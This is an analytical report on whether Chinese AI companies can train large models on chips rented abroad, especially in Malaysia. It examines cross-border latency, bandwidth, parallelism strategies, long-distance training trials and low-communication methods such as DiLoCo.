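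ByteDance's presence is much larger. In *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market*, Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball (2025) identified it as the largest chip-renting customer of Oracle, the American cloud company, and credited the partnership with making Johor the world's second-largest AI hub. The analysts, who sell data of this kind, forecast that the two companies' largest joint cluster would reach 600 to 700 megawatts within a year, and possibly 2 gigawatts by 2028.

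Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) offers a partial check from satellite images and company disclosures. It covers a Johor campus run by DayOne, a developer whose biggest customer is ByteDance, according to Ontiveros and colleagues. Epoch AI estimates that the campus grew from 34,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 282,000 in January 2026 and 584,000 in October. It inferred the October figure by assuming that the final four buildings, which still looked slightly unfinished in April, would need six months to finish and fill up. Epoch AI lists the owner of the chips as unknown, so ByteDance's use of this campus is likely but unproven.

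ByteDance also planned to use about 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia through Aolani Cloud, a Singapore-based firm, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. Tom's Hardware valued the hardware at $2.5 billion. At the time, Aolani operated only about $100 million worth. It is unclear how much of the cluster exists. The Straits Times' *Banks pause US$480 million chip loan tied to China’s ByteDance* reported that banks stopped work on a $480 million loan for Aolani's chips after the US announced its new licensing rule in November 2026.

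Tencent has agreed to lease about 100,000 chips from Oracle for five years at an estimated $7 billion, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Tencent leases 100,000 chips from US tech firm Oracle* (2026). Neither company has named the chips. Tom's Hardware's *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion* puts the price at $1.60 per chip per hour, which fits the H100's generation better than Blackwell. The lease covers several datacentres in Southeast Asia, so Tencent may have medium-sized clusters that could each train a separate model. Tencent had earlier taken a large share of the Japanese cloud firm Datasection's 15,000 Blackwell chips in contracts worth more than $1.2 billion, according to a Financial Times story quoted by Wccftech.

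Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, is the finished Chinese model most clearly linked to Blackwell chips. Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips* relays a report by The Information that Moonshot trained it partly on Blackwell chips from at least two Chinese cloud providers, because no single one had enough. Moonshot's engineers had to improve the connections between separate datacentres, so the model was apparently not trained at a single site. The report doesn't give the datacentres' locations. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had used Blackwell servers in Thailand, probably for training, according to Infobae's *El laboratorio chino Moonshot buscó alquilar en Europa chips de Nvidia vetados* (2026). He published no details of the site's size.

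K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so its trained weights would take up 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Moving them to China over a 10-gigabit-per-second line would take about 75 minutes.

Nearly all of these accounts rely on unnamed sources, and several describe leases without establishing what the company runs on the chips. Even so, the evidence that Chinese companies train important models abroad is strong, because separate newsrooms found it at different companies over more than a year. This evidence contradicts the claim that latency keeps the overseas chips out of large-scale training.

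### DeepSeek and the work that stays in China

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou lab, is the reported exception. The Financial Times' sources said it was training in China on Nvidia chips it had collected before the US bans took effect. It was also working closely with Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, which had stationed a team of engineers at DeepSeek's headquarters. By November 2026, DeepSeek was training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to the Wall Street Journal's sources.

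None of these sources gives latency as DeepSeek's reason for staying in China. DeepSeek had chips there when others did not, and its partnership with Huawei gave it a motive to stay. Staying has probably left it with less computing capacity. In mid-November it began to limit the length of documents its chatbot would read, because it was moving chips from serving users to training. But Moonshot, which rents abroad, has also had to ration its service, so renting abroad does not guarantee enough capacity.

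Other companies also keep some training in China. When a Chinese client wants a model adapted to its private data, the training has to happen there because the data is not allowed to leave the country.

### Running a cluster from another country

Distance still slows engineers down, especially when something goes wrong. At a terminal, each typed character appears 70 milliseconds after the engineer presses the key, which is noticeable but bearable. The delay is much worse with tools that make many small requests one after another. A program in China that inspects 10,000 files on the overseas storage one by one spends 12 minutes waiting for the network, compared with 10 seconds at a round trip of 1 millisecond. Engineers can avoid this wait by running the program on a machine at the site and sending back only the result.

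When a training run goes wrong, it is also quicker for an engineer in China to log in and examine the full checkpoint where it is than to download it. Copying the 12-terabyte checkpoint to China takes 2.7 hours on a 10-gigabit line, and more than five days at the speed of a good public connection. Engineers who log in over the public internet need software that keeps their session running on the cluster when the connection drops, or an interruption could stop whatever they were doing.

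The operator's technicians have to replace broken parts on site, though software can restart the training job from the last checkpoint. If each chip caused one interruption every five years, a cluster of 36,000 chips would have about 20 interruptions a day. INF Tech has no physical access to its chips in Jakarta, according to Indosat. Most cloud customers are in the same position, including a Shanghai company that rents servers in Inner Mongolia, so only part of this difficulty comes from being abroad. The time difference adds little, since Malaysia and Singapore keep the same time as Beijing, and Jakarta and Bangkok are an hour behind.

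Changing the data between experiments can be more awkward. The company that flew its data abroad on hard drives in suitcases spent more than eight weeks refining its data sets and adjusting its training program before the flight, because it expected major changes to be hard once the data was out of the country. A 1-gigabit line could have sent the whole data set seven times in that period. Any careful team would have spent some of that time preparing its data anyway, but with this method, each later correction too big for the company's internet connection would have required another flight.

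The delay is much shorter with a private line. If researchers replace a tenth of a 120-terabyte text corpus, sending the new 12 terabytes takes 2.7 hours at 10 gigabits per second. If they want to filter the existing text differently, they can send the new filter, a few kilobytes of code, and run it on ordinary processors at the site. This works only if the company also pays to store the unfiltered data there.

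A company that rents computing capacity at several overseas sites needs a copy of the training data at each one. It can send the data out of China once, then copy it between the overseas sites without using the Chinese gateways again.

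## Splitting one training run with synchronisation at every step

An overseas cluster that trains a whole model by itself barely uses its link to China. If a company instead splits one run between a site in China and a site in Malaysia, each site needs results from the other in every training step, and its chips may have to wait for those results to arrive. How long they wait depends largely on how the engineers divide the work.

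### Ways to divide the work

A trillion-parameter model is too big for one chip, so engineers always divide it, usually in several ways at once.

In data parallelism, described in the first section, each group of chips has a full copy of the model and works on its own share of the batch. The groups need to synchronise only once per step, but they exchange a lot of data when they do because they have to combine whole gradients.

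Pipeline parallelism gives each group a different set of layers, the blocks of calculation that a text passes through in turn. In the forward pass, each group sends its intermediate results, called activations, to the group with the next layers. In the backward pass, error signals travel through the groups in the opposite order. Engineers split the batch into micro-batches so that the first group can start on a new micro-batch while the next group processes the previous one. Each group exchanges data only with its neighbours, once per micro-batch in each direction.

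Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic inside each layer, so the chips must combine partial results at every layer. In a model with 100 layers, one exchange per layer in both the forward and backward passes makes 200 exchanges in a row. At 70 milliseconds each, they would take 14 seconds for a single micro-batch, which is longer than the whole training step in the reference case. Expert parallelism, which puts the specialised parts of a sparse model on different chips, has a similar problem because the chips also have to exchange data frequently.

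Engineers therefore keep tensor and expert parallelism inside one site. Nvidia recommends using only data and pipeline parallelism between datacentres, as does *AI大模型跨域训练池化调度技术体系白皮书* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from Purple Mountain Laboratories, a Chinese network research institute.

Meta applies the same principle to neighbouring buildings, keeping each copy of the model inside one building and sending only gradients between them. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a cluster in which a message between buildings takes 30 times as long as one within a rack. Normal steps last about 20 seconds. When a chip fails, the copy it belongs to drops out and the others carry on. With 100,000 chips, where something fails every 18 minutes, this raised the productive share of training time from 44 to 80 percent. A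 company with copies of a model in two countries would want the same protection against a cable fault. But Meta's buildings are close together, so its results don't show how well the method works over thousands of kilometres.

### The cost of combining gradients

All-reduce is the operation that adds up the gradients and gives every site the total. Suppose one site is in China and the other in Malaysia. The Chinese site sends the first half of its gradient to Malaysia, while the Malaysian site sends the second half of its gradient to China. Each site adds what it receives to its own values, so each now has the total for one half. They then swap the finished halves. Each direction of the link has carried as much data as one full gradient. The two exchanges happen one after the other, so their latency adds up to one round trip.

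For *M* sites, the time is

*T* = 2(*M* − 1)/*M* × *G*/*B* + *n* × *d*

where *G* is the size of the gradient, *B* is the bandwidth, *n* is the number of exchanges that have to follow one another, and *d* is the delay of each. If the sites form a ring and pass pieces of the gradient around it, *n* is 2(*M* − 1) and *d* is the one-way delay between neighbours.

Each site has thousands of chips, and sending every chip's gradients across the border would be very wasteful. Nvidia's software combines the gradients inside each datacentre, exchanges the combined results between datacentres, then distributes the total to the local chips. The formula for two sites assumes this arrangement.

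In the reference case, a gradient with a trillion 16-bit entries is 16 terabits. It takes 1,600 seconds to cross a 10-gigabit link and 160 seconds to cross a 100-gigabit one. The round trip adds 0.07 seconds. A training step should take 10 seconds, so the split run would be about 160 times slower on the smaller link and 17 times slower on the larger one. Moving the Malaysian site next to the Chinese one would save almost no time if the link's bandwidth stayed the same.

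The company would do better to keep the run at one site. If two equally powerful sites together need 10 seconds to process a batch, one alone needs 20. Adding the second site therefore helps only if synchronisation takes less than 10 seconds, which requires about 1.6 terabits per second. Synchronising in one second would require 16 terabits per second, or 160 of the larger lines in the reference case.

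*Di-PS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested links of 1 to 10 gigabits per second, also ruled out direct training across clusters because of bandwidth and synchronised less often instead.

A bigger batch would make each step longer, so the sites would synchronise less often for the same amount of training. But beyond a point called the critical batch size, extra data barely improves the gradient, so lengthening the steps further wastes chips. Epoch AI estimates that even a very large future run on 2,000 trillion tokens should use batches of no more than about 1.1 billion tokens.

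### Hiding the exchange behind computation

Chips can keep computing while data crosses the border. The backward pass runs from the model's last layer to its first, so the last layer's gradient is ready early, and the software can send it while the chips compute the gradients for the other layers. Nvidia splits the exchange into chunks so that it can send them while the chips do other work.

The backward pass takes roughly two thirds of a training step, or about 6.7 seconds in the reference case. A link of 2.4 terabits per second could send nearly the whole gradient in that time. But the time available may be much shorter. If the chips process the batch as 10 micro-batches and add up the gradients as they go, the totals become final only during the last backward pass. That leaves 0.67 seconds, so fully overlapping the exchange with computation would take 24 terabits per second.

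This method can hide the 70-millisecond delay easily, but it can't hide 160 seconds of transmission behind 10 seconds of computation.

### Why Corning and Nvidia got different results

Two pieces of research on runs split over 1,000 km seem to contradict each other.

*Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (Papavasileiou, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2026) simulated data-parallel training of GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, on 8,192 chips in two datacentres. The datacentres synchronised layer by layer over an 800-gigabit link. When they were 1,000 km apart, training was about 26 times slower on H100s than at 0.3 km, and about 4 times slower on the older A100s. Doubling the bandwidth raised the share of time the chips spent computing by at most 0.66 percent, although the researchers tried this with only 256 chips. They concluded that latency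 was the main bottleneck.

Nvidia reported nearly the opposite in 2025. It trained a 340-billion-parameter model on 3,072 chips, half in Chicago and half in Ashburn, Virginia. The measured round trip between the sites was 21 milliseconds, about twice the minimum for 1,000 km of fibre, yet training ran at 96 percent of its single-site speed.

The most likely explanation is the number of exchanges that had to wait for earlier ones to finish. Training software commonly groups gradients into pieces of 1 to 100 megabytes. On an 800-gigabit link, a 100-megabyte piece takes 1 millisecond to send, while the round trip over 1,000 km takes 10 milliseconds. If the software waits for each piece to finish before it starts the next, the link is idle about 90 percent of the time. GPT-3's gradient is 350 gigabytes at 16 bits per entry, or 3,500 such pieces, which would take 3.5 seconds to send and add 35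 seconds of waiting. Doubling the bandwidth would then save less than 5 percent of the total time. If the software sends the pieces one after another without waiting, the whole exchange takes about 3.5 seconds, because the round-trip delay is added only once.

The same choice has an even bigger effect in the reference case, because the model is larger and the delay longer. The table shows how long a training step would take with 10 seconds of computation and no overlap. The last column assumes 20,000 pieces of 100 megabytes, each of which has to wait for the one before it. A single site would take 20 seconds per step.

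| Bandwidth | Time to send the gradient | Step with one exchange | Step with 20,000 exchanges in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbps | 1,600 s | 1,610 s | 3,010 s |
| 100 Gbps | 160 s | 170 s | 1,570 s |
| 1.6 Tbps | 10 s | 20 s | 1,420 s |
| 16 Tbps | 1 s | 11 s | 1,411 s |

Latency can therefore ruin a split run only if the software handles the exchange badly, and a company that could afford a 16-terabit link would presumably fix its software.

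Another weakness of the simulation is that it assumes chips run at their theoretical peak speed, whereas Nvidia's ran at about half of it. Real chips therefore take longer over each step, which leaves more time for the exchange to overlap with computation. The two slowdowns are also hard to reconcile. An H100 is about three times as fast as an A100, so if training is 26 times slower on H100s and 4 times slower on A100s, the H100s should take about twice as long per step at 1,000 km. But Papavasileiou and colleagues say that the H100s are still faster in absolute terms. The exact multipliers probably don't deserve much weight.

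All four researchers work for Corning, which sells optical fibre, and their paper promotes hollow-core fibre, in which light travels about 50 percent faster than in ordinary fibre. Corning therefore has an interest in finding that propagation delay matters more than bandwidth. Nvidia has the opposite interest, because it sells chips and networking equipment to companies that want to join datacentres. Nvidia also didn't publish the bandwidth between its two sites. If its steps lasted about 10 seconds, the link must have carried at least half a terabit per second, far more than an ordinary leased line. I still give more weight to Nvidia's result, because Nvidia actually ran the training.

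### Epoch AI's design for 23 sites

Epoch AI's 2025 design shows how far a synchronised run could stretch with enough bandwidth. It links 23 sites in the eastern United States in a ring 4,800 km long, slightly more than the straight-line distance from Beijing to Singapore. The sites would train a 72-trillion-parameter model and synchronise after every step of about 5 seconds. A signal would take 24 milliseconds to go round the ring.

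Each link carries 6 petabits (6,000 terabits) per second. Sending the gradient takes about 190 milliseconds and the delay adds 24, so each synchronisation takes roughly 220 milliseconds. Even if none of that time overlaps with computation, training takes less than 5 percent longer. For comparison, Epoch AI calculated that a 10-gigabit internet connection with a latency of 100 milliseconds could synchronise a model of only 560 million parameters within a second. The model in the reference case is about 1,800 times larger.

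Epoch AI estimated that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the datacentres. About $290 million of this would pay for the fibre and its installation, with some 120 fibre pairs along each link. Nobody has built such a network. The estimate is for cable buried beside American highways, so it is of little use for estimating the cost of a cable under the South China Sea.

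If a trillion-parameter run split between China and Malaysia had to meet the same 5 percent limit without any overlap, each synchronisation could take at most half a second. The round trip would take 0.07 seconds of that, so the link would need to carry about 37 terabits per second.

### Splitting the model by layers

Pipeline parallelism can work with much less bandwidth because it sends activations across the border instead of gradients. The amount of data depends on the number of tokens in the batch and the model's width, which is how many numbers represent each token between layers.

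Suppose a dense trillion-parameter model has a width of 25,000 and trains on batches of 4 million tokens. At 16 bits per number, each step sends 1.6 terabits of activations one way and the same amount of error signals back, each a tenth of the gradient's size. A 100-gigabit-per-second line takes 16 seconds to carry 1.6 terabits, so two lines could just about keep up with a 10-second step.

About 6,000 H100s could process such a batch in 10 seconds at the 40 percent efficiency assumed earlier. A run of that size could therefore span the border on two fairly ordinary private lines. But the advantage over data parallelism shrinks as the cluster grows. With 60,000 H100s, the batch would have to contain 40 million tokens to keep the step at 10 seconds, and each direction would carry 16 terabits per step, as much as with data parallelism.

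Delay causes a different problem in a pipeline. A group of chips may have to wait for an error signal from the next group before it can continue, which leaves a gap that engineers call a bubble. One group's bubble can then hold up the others. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GeoPipe*, reduced the gaps by letting each group start more forward passes before the first error signals come back. The delay they can hide is

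*T*(overlap) = Δ*N* × (*T*(forward) + *T*(backward))/2

where Δ*N* is the number of extra forward passes, and the other terms are the times for one forward and one backward pass of a micro-batch. If those two passes take 100 milliseconds together, one extra forward pass hides 50 milliseconds. That is more than the one-way delay of 35 milliseconds in the reference case. The cost is memory, because the chips have to store the activations of every micro-batch that they have started but not finished.

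Dai and colleagues tested the method on 64 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips in three datacentre regions, joined by 120 km of fibre with a total line rate of 3.2 terabits per second. It reduced the share of time lost to bubbles by up to 79 percent compared with a standard schedule, and shortened steps by about 9 percent. The signal takes only 0.6 milliseconds each way over 120 km, so the experiment is better evidence about limited bandwidth than about long delays. But it shows that the technique works on Chinese chips, which is important for any company that wants to combine its domestic stock with another site.

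### Chinese trials over longer distances

Zhou and colleagues published the most detailed Chinese results. They trained a 101-billion-parameter model on 24 Nvidia H20 chips, first in one cluster and then with the model's layers split between two clusters connected by more than 2,000 km of fibre. They also changed the conditions one at a time.

| Test | Time per step |
|---|---|
| One cluster | 60.7 s |
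| Split over two clusters | 68.4 s |
| Split, with communication hidden behind computation | 64.4 s |
| Split, with competing traffic on the link | 171.1 s |
| Split, with competing traffic but reserved capacity | 70.2 s |
| Split, with the link limited to 400 Mbps | 185.3 s |

The basic split run was therefore 89 percent as fast as the single cluster, and hiding the communication raised this to 94 percent. With a batch about four times larger, the split run reached 98 percent even without hiding the communication.

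Latency can explain only a small part of the 7.7 seconds lost in the basic split run. The batch's 15 micro-batches each crossed the link once in each direction, and at about 10 milliseconds per crossing, the delays add up to 0.3 seconds. The amount of data matters much more. If the model had the usual width for its type, 4,096, each crossing carried about 270 megabytes, which takes more than 5 seconds to send at 400 megabits per second.

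The test with competing traffic shows the risk of using a shared connection. Long distances make congestion worse because the signal to slow down takes longer to reach the sender. *Avoiding Cross-Datacenter Collective Congestion via Disaggregated Buffering* (Scazzariello, Rotman and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when gradients from a distant site arrive at the same time as local traffic. By the time the sender slows down, the switches have already dropped many packets. Storing the overflow in spare memory at the destination shortened training steps by up to 14 percent, mostly in simulations. The all-reduce formula leaves out this indirect effect of latency.

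The white paper's experiment was tiny compared with frontier training runs. China Telecom has run larger tests, with 1,024 chips, but over shorter distances. In one, it trained a model the size of GPT-3 over 120 km of fibre at more than 95 percent of single-site speed, according to Developing Telecoms' *China Telecom Completes the Industry's First 1024-GPUs Distributed Lossless AI Computing Cluster*. When the company tested link failures, losing one 800-gigabit wavelength cut efficiency by more than 40 percent, and interruptions of over 100 milliseconds could stop the training.

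Staff at China Telecom and Huawei also used 1,024 chips in two datacentres 120 km apart for a later paper, *Real-World Validation of Long-Haul Cross-Datacenter Network for Large Language Model Training* (Lei, Xu and colleagues, 2026). They limited the loss from distance to 3 percent by controlling each server's traffic and prioritising critical packets.

China Telecom then extended the distance to 500 km by looping fibre between Tianjin and Beijing. A 177-billion-parameter model trained at 97 to 99 percent of single-site speed, according to Developing Telecoms' *China Telecom Completes Pilot Commercial Deployment of LLM Distributed Training*. The link carried 3.2 terabits per second, one thirty-second of the bandwidth on the computing side. At that rate, the model's gradient takes about 0.9 seconds to send, and the trillion-entry gradient of the reference case would take 5 seconds.

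Here are the main results side by side. The Epoch AI row is a calculation and the Corning row a simulation.

| Source | Distance | Bandwidth between sites | Speed compared with one site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papavasileiou and colleagues (Corning) | 1,000 km | 0.8 Tbps | 4% on H100s, 25% on A100s |
| Nvidia | 1,000 km | not published | 96% |
| Epoch AI | 4,800 km ring | 6,000 Tbps | at least 95% |
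| Zhou and colleagues | over 2,000 km | not published | 89 to 98% |
| Developing Telecoms (China Telecom) | 500 km | 3.2 Tbps | 97 to 99% |
| Lei and colleagues | 120 km | not given in the summary | 97% |

China has also built a research network that could support such work inside the country. The Future Network Test Facility connects 40 cities with 55,000 km of fibre. According to Gizmodo, its director, Liu Yunjie, told the state-run Science and Technology Daily that the connected centres are 98 percent as efficient as a single one. That figure matches the best result in the white paper and may come from the same kind of test. *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a blog post by the vendor Introl that draws on the South China Morning Post, says that a training step for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters takes about 16 seconds on the network and would take over 20 seconds longer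 without it.

The network's best-known demonstration moved 72 terabytes about 1,000 km from a radio telescope in 1.6 hours, according to Tom's Hardware. That is 100 gigabits per second, the same as the larger line in the reference case, and at that speed a trillion-entry gradient would take 160 seconds to send. China Electronics News reported in April 2025 that China Mobile had reached 70 gigabits per second over 5,000 km with a protocol that writes data directly into the memory of a distant machine. That distance is closer to the one between Beijing and Malaysia, and the gradient would take almost four minutes at that speed.

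### What a link to Malaysia would require

Synchronising a trillion-parameter model between China and Malaysia in about one second would require 16 terabits per second in each direction. One pair of fibres in a modern submarine cable could carry that. The Asia Link Cable, for example, has a capacity of 26 terabits per second per pair. *28.09 Tbit/s 12000 km超高容量距离积单模光纤传输系统* (Jiang, Yi and colleagues, 2022) reports a laboratory test that sent 28 terabits per second through a single fibre over 12,000 km, using 129 wavelengths. At the same rate per wavelength, 16 terabits per second would take 74 wavelengths.

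A very large user might be able to afford the connection. A broker asked $15,500 a month for a 100-gigabit line between Singapore and Japan, and at that price 160 lines would cost about $2.5 million a month. Renting 36,000 chips at an assumed $2 an hour each would cost about $53 million a month. A line into mainland China would probably cost more than the broker's price, but anyone buying this much capacity would negotiate for a whole fibre pair instead of 160 separate lines.

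Getting permission and capacity onshore could be harder. The traffic would have to pass through the state carriers' gateways, and 16 terabits per second is 160 times the total bandwidth planned for Shantou's gateway when it opened in 2021. The carriers would have to install dedicated equipment and reserve a large part of their international capacity for one customer. At the other end of the cable, the company would need equally large land connections from the landing point to the datacentre. A project of this size would also be difficult to keep secret.

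The link would need a backup on a different cable, since repairs at sea can take weeks. China Telecom's trials aimed to restore a broken connection within 50 milliseconds. Between China and Malaysia, a signal reporting a fault at the far end would take about 35 milliseconds to arrive, leaving little time to switch routes. Meta's approach of letting the remaining copies continue without the missing one is probably more realistic. The equipment would also have to keep track of about 140 gigabytes of data in transit at any moment.

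Few companies have a good reason to do this, because the largest overseas sites are already big enough for frontier training. A company that outgrows one campus in Johor could connect it to another in the same state. The distance would be similar to or shorter than those in the 120-km trials, and the gradients would not have to cross the Chinese border.

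## Splitting one training run with infrequent synchronisation

If a training run split between China and Malaysia synchronises after every step, the link needs a bandwidth of at least 1.6 terabits per second to make the second site worth adding. It needs far less if each site trains alone for many steps between synchronisations. The best-known method for doing this is DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023.

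### How DiLoCo works

The sites start with identical copies of the model, and each trains its copy on a different part of the data. They exchange nothing for *H* steps. Each site uses an ordinary optimiser, called the inner optimiser, to update its copy after every step, so the copies gradually diverge.

At the end of the round, each site subtracts its current parameters from those it started with:

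Δᵢ = θ(*t* − *H*) − θᵢ(*t*)

Here θ(*t* − *H*) is the shared model at the start of the round and θᵢ(*t*) is site *i*'s copy at the end. The *M* sites then average their differences using all-reduce, the operation that combines gradients in ordinary training:

Δ = (1/*M*) × Σ Δᵢ

DiLoCo treats this average as if it were a gradient. A second optimiser, the outer optimiser, applies it to the old shared model, and every site starts the next round from the result:

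θ(*t*) = OuterOpt(θ(*t* − *H*), Δ)

Suppose a parameter starts the round at 1.00 and ends it at 0.90 in China and 0.96 in Malaysia. The differences are 0.10 and 0.04, which average 0.07. Subtracting that from 1.00 gives 0.93, the same as averaging the two copies. DiLoCo's outer optimiser also uses momentum, which carries forward the direction of updates from earlier rounds. If those updates also lowered this parameter, the new value will be below 0.93. The researchers found that momentum produced much better models than plain averaging.

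Each site keeps its inner optimiser's state, so synchronising a trillion-parameter model means sending 2 terabytes per round at 16 bits per parameter. If a round has 500 steps of 10 seconds each, the sites train for 5,000 seconds and then wait 160 seconds for a 100-gigabit-per-second line to carry the data, which leaves the chips idle 3 percent of the time. On a 10-gigabit-per-second line, they wait 1,600 seconds and the chips are idle 24 percent of the time.

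Latency is negligible at this frequency. A 60-day run would synchronise about 1,000 times, and round trips of 70 milliseconds each would add up to just over a minute.

### Sending the model in fragments

DiLoCo reduces total traffic by a factor of *H*, but each round's traffic still arrives at once, so the link is idle for most of the round and then overloaded. Streaming DiLoCo, a 2025 refinement, spreads the traffic out by dividing the model into *P* fragments and synchronising them in turn. Each fragment still crosses the border only once every *H* steps, and the outer optimiser handles it as before.

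The sites also keep training while a fragment is in transit. A site sends its version at one step and receives the merged version τ steps later. By then the merged version is slightly out of date, but this does little harm if τ is small.

The third saving comes from sending each number in 4 bits instead of 16. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) reports tests of the combined method on models of 35 million to 1 billion parameters, with two or four copies that synchronised every 30 or 100 steps. Together, the three changes reduce the bandwidth needed by a factor of about 100 compared with ordinary data parallelism, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

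The sites still have to advance in step. If one is slow or loses its connection, the others wait.

### Training without waiting for every site

Google removed that restriction in April 2026 with Decoupled DiLoCo. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a system of learners and a synchroniser. Each learner is a group of chips that trains a copy of the model, and the synchroniser runs on ordinary processors. One site can host several learners.

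Learners never wait for each other. After each step, a learner reports how many steps and tokens it has processed since it last received each fragment. When a fragment is due, the synchroniser waits until a minimum number of learners, the quorum, have reported. It collects the fragment from them, merges the versions, applies the outer optimiser and sends the result to all the learners. Each learner overwrites its own version with it. In most of its experiments, Google set the quorum at one, so a single working learner was enough to keep the run going.

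Learners that have done more work count for more in the merger. The weight of each is

*w* = tokens × (tokens ÷ steps)

Suppose a learner in Malaysia processes 96 million tokens in 24 steps while one in China processes 48 million in 12. Both average 4 million tokens per step, so the Malaysian learner gets twice the weight. If the Chinese learner had taken 24 steps to process its 48 million tokens, the Malaysian learner would get four times its weight. The formula gives more weight to larger batches because they produce more reliable updates.

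A quorum of one has a drawback, since the synchroniser could merge updates from one fast learner at a time and leave the rest out. It therefore uses any spare time to wait for more reports:

slack = τ × step time − (time to reach the quorum + time to synchronise)

With τ = 2 and 10-second steps, the window is 20 seconds. If the quorum forms almost at once and synchronisation takes 7 seconds, the synchroniser could wait up to 13 seconds for slower learners, but it waits less to leave a safety margin.

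Google also changed how the synchroniser averages the updates. Updates from different learners point in nearly perpendicular directions, so averaging *M* of them shortens the result by a factor of about √*M*. The new method averages their lengths and directions separately, which keeps the update's size stable when learners join or leave. With 16 learners, using this method for all but the model's embedding layer raised the average score on vision benchmarks from 28.2 to 33.6.

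### What Google tested

Google simulated how much bandwidth training a 5-billion-parameter model would need for the chips to spend 90 percent of their time computing. The simulation split the model into 24 fragments and sent one at every step.

| Method | Two sites, 1-second steps | Eight sites, 1-second steps | Two sites, 5-second steps | Eight sites, 5-second steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 104 Gbps | 183 Gbps | 21 Gbps | 37 Gbps |
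| Decoupled DiLoCo, 16-bit messages | 1.7 Gbps | 3.0 Gbps | 0.34 Gbps | 0.59 Gbps |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 4-bit messages | 0.43 Gbps | 0.75 Gbps | 0.08 Gbps | 0.15 Gbps |

The absolute figures look too low for continuous traffic, so the ratio between the methods is more useful. Each fragment is one twenty-fourth of the 5 billion parameters, or 3.3 gigabits at 16 bits per parameter. Sending one every second should therefore take 3.3 gigabits per second, about twice the simulated figure for two sites. Allowing each fragment two steps to arrive doesn't reduce the bandwidth needed, because two fragments are then in transit at any moment.

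The models were actually trained, and their quality was close to that of conventionally trained ones. At 9 billion parameters, the model trained with eight learners averaged 68.0 on text benchmarks, against 67.8 for ordinary data parallelism, and 55.3 on vision benchmarks, against 56.2. The vision score was also lower at 2 and 5 billion parameters, by 0.6 and 2.1 points. But when Google trained the 5-billion-parameter model for longer, on a trillion tokens, the two methods produced models that scored within 0.3 points of each other on both kinds of benchmark.

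Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners in four regions of the United States. The links carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes as relatively achievable over existing connections between datacentres. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation, and about as fast as when all the learners were in one datacentre. The factor of 20 overstates the method's advantage, because Google had made no effort to reserve bandwidth for the conventional run. Its researchers call that comparison somewhat contrived. The comparison with a single datacentre is more useful, because it shows that the system can hide both the delay and the transmission time over real long-distance links.

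Other simulations tested resilience to chip failures. With 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year on average, eight learners spent 88 percent of their time on useful work. The figure was 58 percent for conventional training, even with software that lets the run continue on fewer chips after a failure. With only two learners it was 70 percent, because each failure affected half the system. A company with one site in China and one in Malaysia would therefore do better to run several learners at each.

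### The reference case

The bandwidth that a continuous stream of fragments needs is

*B* = *G* ÷ (*H* × step time)

where *G* is the size of one full set of parameters in the format used for the messages. For two sites, each direction of the link has to carry this much. The table applies the formula to a trillion-parameter model with 10-second steps.

| Steps between exchanges of the same fragment | 16-bit messages | 4-bit messages |
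|---|---|---|
| 24 | 67 Gbps | 17 Gbps |
| 100 | 16 Gbps | 4 Gbps |
| 500 | 3.2 Gbps | 0.8 Gbps |

With Google's settings, an ordinary 100-gigabit leased line would have capacity to spare even with 16-bit messages. An ordinary 10-gigabit leased line would be too slow even with 4-bit messages, but it could keep up with them if the sites exchanged each fragment every 40 steps or more.

The 70-millisecond round trip takes up 0.35 percent of the 20-second window. A delay of 300 milliseconds, far longer than on any route considered here, would take up 1.5 percent. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, modelled much slower links and found that latency had no significant effect at DiLoCo's message sizes, although efficiency fell as the number of sites grew.

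Packet loss is a bigger problem than delay. A single classic TCP connection on a lossy route carries 20 megabits per second, so sending 17 gigabits per second would take more than 800 connections. A company would want a private line for this reason alone.

The bandwidth required also depends on the type of model. The sites have to synchronise all of a sparse model's parameters, including those that a given token doesn't use. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, would need 187 gigabits per second at 16 bits per parameter and 47 at 4 bits, with the same interval and step time. A sparse model also does less arithmetic per parameter, which leaves less computation to overlap with the data transfer. Google tested sparse models, but the largest used only 3.8 billion parameters per token.

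A broken cable would do limited harm. After a short break, the normal cycle of fragments brings a learner back up to date. After a long one, the learner needs a copy of the parameters and the inner optimiser's state from another learner. Google puts the two together at three times the size of the model, which is 6 terabytes at 16 bits and would take 8 minutes to send on a 100-gigabit line. Under Google's rules, the rest of the system has to wait if a recovery takes more than *H* steps, which is 4 minutes here. The other site would therefore lose a few minutes of training after each serious fault, provided nothing else was using the line.

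### Larger models and more sites

By late 2026, nobody had published a frontier-scale model trained with this family of methods. The largest by parameter count is DiLoCoX-107B, with 107 billion parameters. 0G Labs (2026), a company that builds a blockchain for AI, said it trained this model in July 2025 over links of 1 gigabit per second. It developed the technology with China Mobile, so at least one state carrier already has experience with low-communication training. In March 2026, 0G Labs began to retrain the model in public and promised to release its parameters and training records, which outsiders would need to judge its quality. Covenant-72B, which 70 contributors trained over the internet, has 72 billion parameters.

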